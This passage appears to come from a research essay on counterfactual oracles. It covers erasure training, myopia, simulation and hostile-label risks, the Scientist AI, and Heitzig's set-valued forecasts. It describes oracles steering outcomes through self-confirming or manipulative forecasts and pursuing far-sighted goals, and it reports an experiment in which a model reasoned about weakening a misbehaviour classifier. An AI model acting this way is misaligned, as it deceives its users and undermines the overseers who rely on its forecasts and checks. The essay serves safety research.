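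Operators of counterfactual oracles could accidentally create the same kind of selection. If they tested the two oracles in the contracts example on separate companies and kept the one with the better record, they would keep the one that always forecasts 7. They could avoid this by testing both on the same company. Suppose that in 90% of years they publish a forecast from one of the two, chosen at random, and in the other 10% they erase both forecasts and score them. Contracts are then in force in 45% of years, whichever oracle is being scored. The average squared error is 1.65 for the oracle that forecasts 6 and 2.65 for the other, so the operators would correctly keep the one that forecasts 6.

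### Episode boundaries in recent training

Episodes have become harder to define in language model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the model ends an episode by producing an end marker, so the episode's length depends on what the model has learned. Some developers limit episode length by giving zero reward to responses above a certain length. A counterfactual oracle needs a different boundary, because an erased episode has to stay open long after the answer is complete.

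Some developers deliberately train across episodes, as *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) does to help language models learn from experience. Training an oracle this way would reward its performance beyond a single question, so it could gain from making later questions easier.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose optimising an agent over a short horizon while using a reward that takes the longer term into account. This is meant to stop the agent from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward and whose harm people can't recognise. A counterfactual oracle that answers in one step already has a short horizon, but one that reasons at length before answering might benefit from a similar restriction.

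There is little direct evidence that trained language models pursue reward beyond the current episode. In one experiment, researchers built a model to exploit flaws in its training, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, although nobody would apply the classifier in that episode. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers designed the model to misbehave.

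### Procedures that fit the same record

Even a perfect training record leaves open what an oracle is computing. *underspecification of oracle ai* considers an oracle trained on historical data in which its predictions never affected the outcome. Many internal procedures give the same answers on such data but different ones once people read them. Four of them can be applied to a company whose unread profit averages 6:

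| What the oracle looks for | Answer on historical data | Answer when people will read it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected profit if nobody reads the forecast | 6 | 6 |
| A forecast that will be correct once people read it | 6 | 10.5 |
| A forecast that makes later questions easier | 6 | 7 in the contracts example |
| An accurate forecast that it can later help come true | 6 | 6, followed by attempts to keep the profit at 6 |

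The post calls an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. Such an oracle is necessarily myopic, but a myopic oracle could still choose a self-confirming forecast to earn more reward in the current episode.

Randomly erasing answers adds examples that historical data lack, because people would normally have read those answers. If the oracle forecasts 10.5 and the company earns 6, its squared error is 20.25, and the update lowers the forecast. Training also corrects the forecast of 7. However, it can't correct the fourth procedure, which gives the right answer, 6, in every erased episode. The dangerous behaviour would come later, and only if the oracle had a chance to influence the profit.

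An oracle can also correctly predict what would happen if its answer went unread, yet use that answer to influence the real world. The post compares this to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the question is about fiction, but might choose an answer that impresses their friends. Similarly, an oracle with several equally accurate phrasings could choose one for its effect on the real world.

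The post considers a counterfactual oracle safer only to the extent that training makes it consequence-blind. Whether it does depends on which imaginary world the oracle predicts, how it represents that world, and whether other oracles affect it. An oracle might know that people will read its answer but aim to predict what would happen if they didn't, or it might believe that nobody ever reads its answers. The post considers the second kind safer but much harder to build, because an oracle could work out the truth from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

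Far-sighted goals can also take forms the operators would not expect. An oracle that wanted to maximise its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that wanted to minimise its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Either could distort its predictions about the unread world to bring about the outcome it wanted in the real one.

### Whether myopia is the default

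A commenter on *underspecification of oracle ai* thought it obvious that oracles would be myopic by default, and wondered why the post discussed the alternatives at such length. A co-author replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushed towards it and nobody could yet test for it reliably. Dai, by contrast, thinks gradient descent would remove far-sightedness. Both views could be right if far-sightedness reduces accuracy in the case Dai describes but doesn't affect training scores in the case the post describes.

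Training may favour a safe procedure because it is simpler. Both an oracle that honestly reports its estimates and one that works out which report will score best have to estimate the probabilities. The second must also do an extra calculation, which gains it nothing in training if the scoring rule is proper. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues similarly argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that prediction is the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is so simple. But they also say that a trained language model could be an agent that maximises long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They conclude that if people know only that a model was trained to predict, no use of it is safe.

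*Non-myopia stories* describes several ways in which myopic training could still produce far-sighted behaviour. In its running example, an AI is rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. The AI could acquire long-term goals by simulating a person who has them, or an outer selection process could favour versions that collect more stamps over many days. A commenter objected that selection would produce only habits that had led to stamps in the past, not an agent that plans to collect as many as possible. Another replied that agents that plan ahead would outperform those relying on habit, so selection would eventually favour them. Either result would be a problem for an oracle, because even an unplanned habit of forecasting 7 would mislead readers.

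### Hypotheses that predict well and then deviate

An oracle could care only about its current episode and still give a dangerous answer because of what it believes. In Dai's example, an oracle thinks it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change its training label at a particular point. They could choose a label that leads the oracle to give an answer that would help them take over if an identical oracle gave it in the real world.

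A Bayes mixture shows why a good record doesn't rule this out. Suppose that a true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.001 and the simulation hypothesis with 0.01. They make identical predictions until one important question, so every erased outcome changes both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at ten to one. Suppose that all the other hypotheses have by then lost their weight. If the true hypothesis predicts a profit of 6 and the other a recorded profit of 20, the mixture forecasts

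(10 × 20 + 1 × 6)/11 = 18.7

If the starting weights were swapped, the forecast would be 7.3. The forecast therefore depends on how plausible the oracle found the simulation before it saw any data, and no amount of earlier data can change that. The limit on a Bayes mixture's total error allows this error, and if people read the forecast, the error would not show up in any score.

Armstrong's proposal to give simulated worlds a prior probability of zero would rule out the hypothesis that the oracle is in a simulation, but only if the operators could build that prior into the oracle. Redwood Research describes a similar problem for AIs that seek reward. Distant people or AIs could promise to reward an action much later, or to run many copies of the AI in simulations with different incentives. Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give, but they can't stop others from making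 competing offers. It is uncertain whether an AI would respond to such offers.

### Labels under hostile control

A hostile party could also take control of the source of the labels in the real world. Dai's examples are an unaligned AI and an unfriendly government, either of which might already exist. An accurate oracle that expects this would predict the hostile party's label, just as it would pass on a future message from a harmful agent.

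Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a hostile party takes control of the company's accounts and enters a profit of 20 instead of 6. Over a year, the chance is about 11.4%, and the best forecast rises to 7.59. Over one month, the best forecast is only 6.14, so forecasting over a shorter period reduces the problem.

Operators could do better by asking for the most likely value. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for naming a value and its probability would lead the oracle to answer "6, with probability 0.886". The hostile party would then need more than a 50% chance of taking control to change the named value.

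This protection is much weaker for written answers. If an honest process could produce any of 1,000 equally likely texts, each would have a probability of about 0.09%. A single text chosen by the hostile party would have a probability of 11.4%, so the oracle would give that text as its answer. A text could also contain instructions that help the hostile party take control, which a profit forecast could hardly do.

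### Unsafe approximations

Dai's last worry is that an oracle may be unable to predict something exactly and may use a dangerous approximation instead. For example, it might predict a person's decisions by modelling a similar agent whose values aren't human. Hubinger and colleagues expect language models to simulate the people who write the text and their immediate surroundings in the most detail, and other parts of the world in less, because extra detail improves predictions less and less.

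Erasures would reveal frequent mistakes, because the operators could compare the predictions with what the person actually decided. A random sample could easily miss occasional mistakes, just as it could miss rare disasters. If the approximation got worse because the questions had changed, continued training would eventually correct it, but Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly in the meantime, possibly harmfully.

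## Whether the unread world is the right one to ask about

Even if training succeeds and the oracle correctly predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, people use that answer in a world where they have read it. For the company with *b* = 6, the oracle forecasts 6, but the company earns 7.8 once people read the forecast. How useful the forecast is depends on who reads it and what they have to decide.

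### Warnings that people act on

The unread outcome suits warnings because a warning should describe what happens if nobody takes precautions. For example, a factory might have a 30% chance of an accident next year if its managers hear no forecast. A forecast of 10% or less doesn't change what they do. Each percentage point above 10% leads them to take more precautions, which cuts the chance of an accident by 1.25 points. A forecast of 30% therefore lowers the chance to 5%.

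A counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%, and the managers' precautions reduce the chance to 5%. An oracle that has to be right after publication needs the forecast *q* that solves

*q* = 30 − 1.25(*q* − 10)

which is 18.9. If the oracle publishes 18.9%, the forecast is correct, but the managers take fewer precautions. An accident is then almost four times as likely as after the counterfactual warning.

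With ε = 0.01, erasure keeps one warning in a hundred from the managers, which raises the average chance of an accident from 5% to 5.25%. That may be acceptable for a factory. If the question were about a deadly epidemic, the operators would have to leave an erased warning unread while people died, and they might read it anyway.

Readers may also stop trusting the oracle. After forecasts of 30%, the managers would see accidents in 5% of years, and might conclude that the oracle exaggerates. If they began to treat a 30% forecast as 5%, they would take no precautions and the accident rate would return to 30%. The operators could show them how often accidents followed erased warnings, since the forecasts can be checked against those cases.

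Some answers are just as useful whichever world they describe. In *Contest*, one entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on an AI alignment forum over a future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the ones readers actually rated highest. A good argument in a predicted post is just as good if people read it early. The entrant thought this was safe because the oracle would show people something close to what they would have written themselves. A commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate readers, and someone suggested in reply that the oracle predict a research team's private forum instead.

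### Questions with the same best answer either way

It matters much less which world the oracle describes if the question is top answer preserving, as defined earlier. Armstrong and O'Rourke state the condition formally for a low-bandwidth oracle whose list of permitted answers includes a blank, ∅. For a reward *R*, it is

argmax E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(*R*(*o*′))

where "argmax" means the answer *o*′ on the list with the highest expected reward. The left side finds the best answer if people see a blank, and the right side finds the best answer without that assumption. The answer may still influence the outcome, as long as it doesn't change which answer comes first.

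For example, the operators might ask which of the 26 fictional companies will earn the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward for a similar question about shares, which depends on the rank of the named company:

*R* = (26 − rank)/25

The most profitable company earns 25 if nobody reads an answer, and the next earns 24. Suppose a company's profit rises by 3% if the oracle names it. Naming the second company would raise its profit to 24.72, which still leaves it in second place. The oracle's reward is 0.96 for naming the second company and 1 for naming the first, so the question is top answer preserving.

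If being named raised a company's profits by 30%, the second company would earn 31.2 if named and come first. Any of the six companies with unread profits of 20 or more would come first if named, so a low-bandwidth oracle would get full reward for naming any of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst ones to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. A counterfactual oracle would still name the company that earns 25 when the answer is unread.

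### Choosing what happens after an erasure

Operators can choose which unread world the oracle predicts by deciding in advance what they will do after an erasure. *Contest* gives the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing their results. The oracle then predicts which team would outperform the others most consistently.

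The oracle would rarely get feedback, because only two of every million erasures would draw a pair that includes the team it named. With ε = 0.01, that is one question in 50 million. The funder could instead ask for the probability that one team would beat the other in every possible pair, and score only the probability for the pair drawn. Every erasure would then yield a label, and honest probabilities would still be the oracle's best answer for every pair.

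A low-bandwidth oracle could answer the same question with less trouble. It names a team, the funder supports that team and another chosen at random, and the oracle earns a reward if, after a year, the funder judges its choice better. This tests every answer, but the named team may do better partly because people know that the oracle chose it.

Advice about actions is harder to score. In another entry, the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, and people then do it. The committee could ask "What would happen if the next action is X?" for many actions and choose among them by their predicted consequences. To score one of these predictions after an erasure, people must do X. If the committee asks about 50 actions with separate draws and ε = 0.01, there is a 39% chance that people will have to carry out at least one of them before anyone has seen its predicted consequences.

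The operators could refuse to carry out actions that look dangerous, but then the predictions about those actions would go unscored, which would introduce the same bias as any other selectively missing outcomes. A question like the earlier one about a medical treatment can't be scored at all if nobody would run the trial without the oracle's recommendation.

### Readers who need to know what will really happen

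Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that a counterfactual answer may not mean anything real to its readers, since "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, starts from this problem in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. Someone who has read an answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. Heitzig argues that if the outcome depends on what that person believes, the answer describes the wrong world.

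Suppose a company's shares are worth buying only if it earns more than 7. An investor who relies on the counterfactual forecast of 6 won't buy, although the company will earn 7.8. Similarly, the factory's managers need to know that the risk is 30% without precautions, but their insurer should charge for the 5% risk that remains after they have read the warning. A premium based on the oracle's forecast would be six times as high as it should be.

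How much this matters depends on how many people react. Suppose publishing the forecast to all investors adds 1.8 to the company's profit, and the effect is proportional to the share of investors who read it. A forecast that reaches 1% of them then adds only 0.018, so the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the forecast is almost exactly what those investors want to know.

The operators could also tell the insurer privately how often accidents have followed published warnings. That figure would come from read episodes, and it would stay correct as long as the managers didn't change their precautions because of it. If the operators published it as a new forecast, it could again affect the accidents it was meant to predict.

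### When people notice that no answer came

An erased answer can still affect people, because they may notice that it is missing. Suppose investors are used to seeing a forecast every January, and its absence worries them enough to reduce the company's profit from 6 to 5.4. The oracle's best answer is then 5.4, which is correct for a year in which the forecast disappears but is not what the company would earn if no oracle existed.

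The size of this effect may depend on ε. Investors would get used to gaps if half of all forecasts disappeared, whereas one gap in a thousand years would attract attention. The reward formula gives the same best answer for every ε only if people react to silence in the same way whatever ε is. Investors who understood and trusted the random draw would know that a gap is not evidence about the company. The operators could also keep their questions secret so that outsiders wouldn't notice a missing answer, but the operators themselves would still know they had asked.

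Operators can deliberately widen the gap between the two worlds. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a predictor has less opportunity to use its influence if it describes a world in which nobody sees its predictions. But other AI systems could still carry its influence indirectly, so they think the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AIs. The wider the operators make the gap, the less the answer may apply to their own world. For instance, a profit forecast for an AI chip maker would be of little use if it assumed that nobody had built powerful AI.

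### The Scientist AI's questions

The same problem arises in recent work on the Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates probabilities without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes questions that assume the system's output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it. Each question should have exactly one correct probability, so that the system can't choose an answer for its effects.

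This runs into a technical problem if the system is certain that people will read its answer. The probability of an event *Y* given that the answer goes unread is

P(*Y* and unread)/P(unread)

and if P(unread) is zero, the fraction is undefined. A contradictory premise could then leave several outputs open, which the design tries to prevent with extra safeguards. Random erasure avoids the problem because it makes the premise true with probability ε. The paper also suggests that a second copy of the system could estimate whether an answer would do harm, so that the operators could withhold it.

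In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask a broader set of questions during training: how likely an event would be if the system were to output *q*, for several values of *q*, including ones it might not actually output. For the company, an output of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and an output of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. These questions include the effect of each possible answer, although Heitzig reads the proposal as a question about an answer with no effect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers remains an open problem. If several forecasts would each come true if given, they suggest picking one without regard to its consequences, such as the one that commits least about the future.

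*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and a larger group, moves further from the unread world. It treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, a change made from outside, and asks the predictor what would follow. A forecast *q* is consistent if

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

where *Q* is the predictor's probability for the event *y* in the context *x*. The same condition applied to the company gives 10.5, and for the factory it gives 18.9%. If several forecasts satisfy it, the audited criteria mentioned earlier can favour the safest. If none does, the program outside the predictor can release one that comes close.

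In the factory example, a safety check wouldn't necessarily catch the weak warning. The paper's check compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the harm from withholding it. The chance of an accident is 18.9% after the consistent forecast and 30% if the system releases nothing, so the forecast passes. The managers could get the stronger warning by asking instead how likely an accident is if the system releases nothing. The predictor could in principle answer this, because "no prediction" is one of the outputs the paper models.

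### A set of forecasts instead of one

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn. He worries that when several different forecasts would each come true if announced, a capable system could learn to use its freedom to choose among them. In his example, which resembles the earlier bank run, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, that figure becomes correct, although 80% is unstable.

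He therefore has the oracle report a set of values by a fixed rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the outcome that the oracle expects if it announces the set *C*, and *f*(∅) the outcome it expects if it gives no answer. Requiring only that *f*(*C*) lie in *C* is not enough to determine which set to report. The set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

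Heitzig's stronger condition is

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

Readers may act on any subset *C*′ of the announced set. The condition requires the announced set to contain exactly the outcomes that could follow. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, every valid answer includes the outcome that would follow if nothing were announced.

To find such a set, let *F*(*C*) be the set of outcomes of all parts of *C*. A larger set has more parts, so adding values to *C* never removes anything from *F*(*C*). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an operation with this property on all subsets leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of the unchanged sets lies inside all the others. The oracle reports this smallest set, which exists even if reactions have sudden jumps.

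The calculation is simple for the company if the oracle may report only intervals. An interval from *l* to *u* becomes the interval from

min(6, 4.2 + 0.6*l*) to max(6, 4.2 + 0.6*u*)

The calculation starts at 6, the profit under silence. The interval's upper end then takes the same values as the repeated corrections, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and is within 0.01 of 10.5 after twelve rounds. Another round would leave the interval from 6 to 10.5 unchanged. The oracle uses predicted reactions, so the operators don't have to publish the intermediate forecasts.

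To prove that the answer runs from baseline to equilibrium, Heitzig assumes, as before, that reactions have no jumps, that higher forecasts never lower the outcome, and that the reaction to a range stays within the reactions to its individual values. If investors who read "6 to 10.5" act on the midpoint, 8.25, the company earns 9.15, which lies between the profits that forecasts of 6 and 10.5 would produce. If the vagueness of the range frightened them and the company earned only 5, the interval would be wrong. Heitzig's proof is for probabilities, but he extends the general construction to other quantities, and the company's profit fits if it has an upper limit.

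The proof doesn't cover the factory, where a higher forecast makes an accident less likely, but the general rule still gives an answer. The risk is 30% if no one reads a forecast and 5% if people read "30%", so both belong in the interval. If people react no more extremely to ranges than to single forecasts, the oracle reports "5% to 30%".

### What a set leaves unsolved

The reader still has to act on the set. An investor who should buy only if profits exceed 7 can't tell from "6 to 10.5" whether to buy. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could use the highest probability of harm in a set and defer a decision if the set is too wide, but this would not help someone who needs a single number.

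The rule also leaves designers with choices. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, silence leads to a 40% chance of success, and vague answers unsettle the founder. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because someone who started at 40% and kept asking would drift down to 10%. A variant that must include every self-confirming value gives 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two a real modelling decision, though designers can make it before anyone asks a question.

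The unread outcome still matters as the starting point. Suppose the founder reacts to single forecasts as before, but no longer overreacts to ranges. If the chance of success with the forecast unread were 79%, the interval would run from 10% to 79%. If it were 81%, the interval would run from 81% to 90%. A two-point error in the counterfactual forecast would then change the answer from a wide, mostly pessimistic range to a narrow, optimistic one.

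Heitzig also leaves open how the oracle should learn people's reactions to forecasts it never publishes, since only the published report gets a label. If the oracle predicted that each unit added to a forecast would raise the company's profit by 0.65 instead of 0.6, the upper end of the interval would rise from 10.5 to 12. The company's next accounts would show whether the oracle had correctly predicted the reaction to the published interval, but not whether it had correctly predicted the reactions to the single forecasts that produced it.

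### Accuracy after publication

Research on performative prediction usually aims for a single forecast that remains correct after publication. As Heitzig recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that such forecasts of social events were impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered them using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the theorem implies that if the outcome's actual probability changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the forecast must equal that probability at some point. The factory's forecast of 18.9% is such a point. The theorem guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, but that forecast may not be the one that protects the workers.

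Scoring adds a further difficulty. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a forecaster can sometimes score higher with an incorrect announcement than with a self-confirming one. In Heitzig's design, a network is scored on how accurately it predicts the reaction to each possible report, and a separate search program uses the fixed rule to select the report. This works as long as training doesn't reward the network for its effect on the search. A network that optimized for that effect could misstate the reactions to reports that nobody would publish, much as the forecaster in Boeken and colleagues' setting could misstate the risk of an option that the government wouldn't choose.

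The two examples show what each approach gives its readers:

| Approach | Company forecast | Profit after publication | Accident forecast | Accident risk after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 6 | 7.8 | 30% | 5% |
| Consistent after publication | 10.5 | 10.5 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Set-valued, if readers act on the midpoint | 6 to 10.5 | 9.15 | 5% to 30% | 20.6% |

A defender of the counterfactual oracle can point to the accident column, where the forecasts that turn out wrong after publication do the most good. Heitzig can reply that this benefit depends on managers treating the number as a warning. The insurer and the investor want to know what will happen, so for them the counterfactual forecast is wrong. Defenders of Bengio's approach can add that a system that predicts the effect of every possible release could serve both kinds of reader, if its predictions were accurate.

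Erasures could help with that accuracy by giving the set-valued oracle data on what happens when no one reads a forecast, which is where its calculation starts. To learn how people react to other forecasts, the operators could occasionally publish a random number, but they would then be giving investors figures that the operators themselves had no reason to believe.
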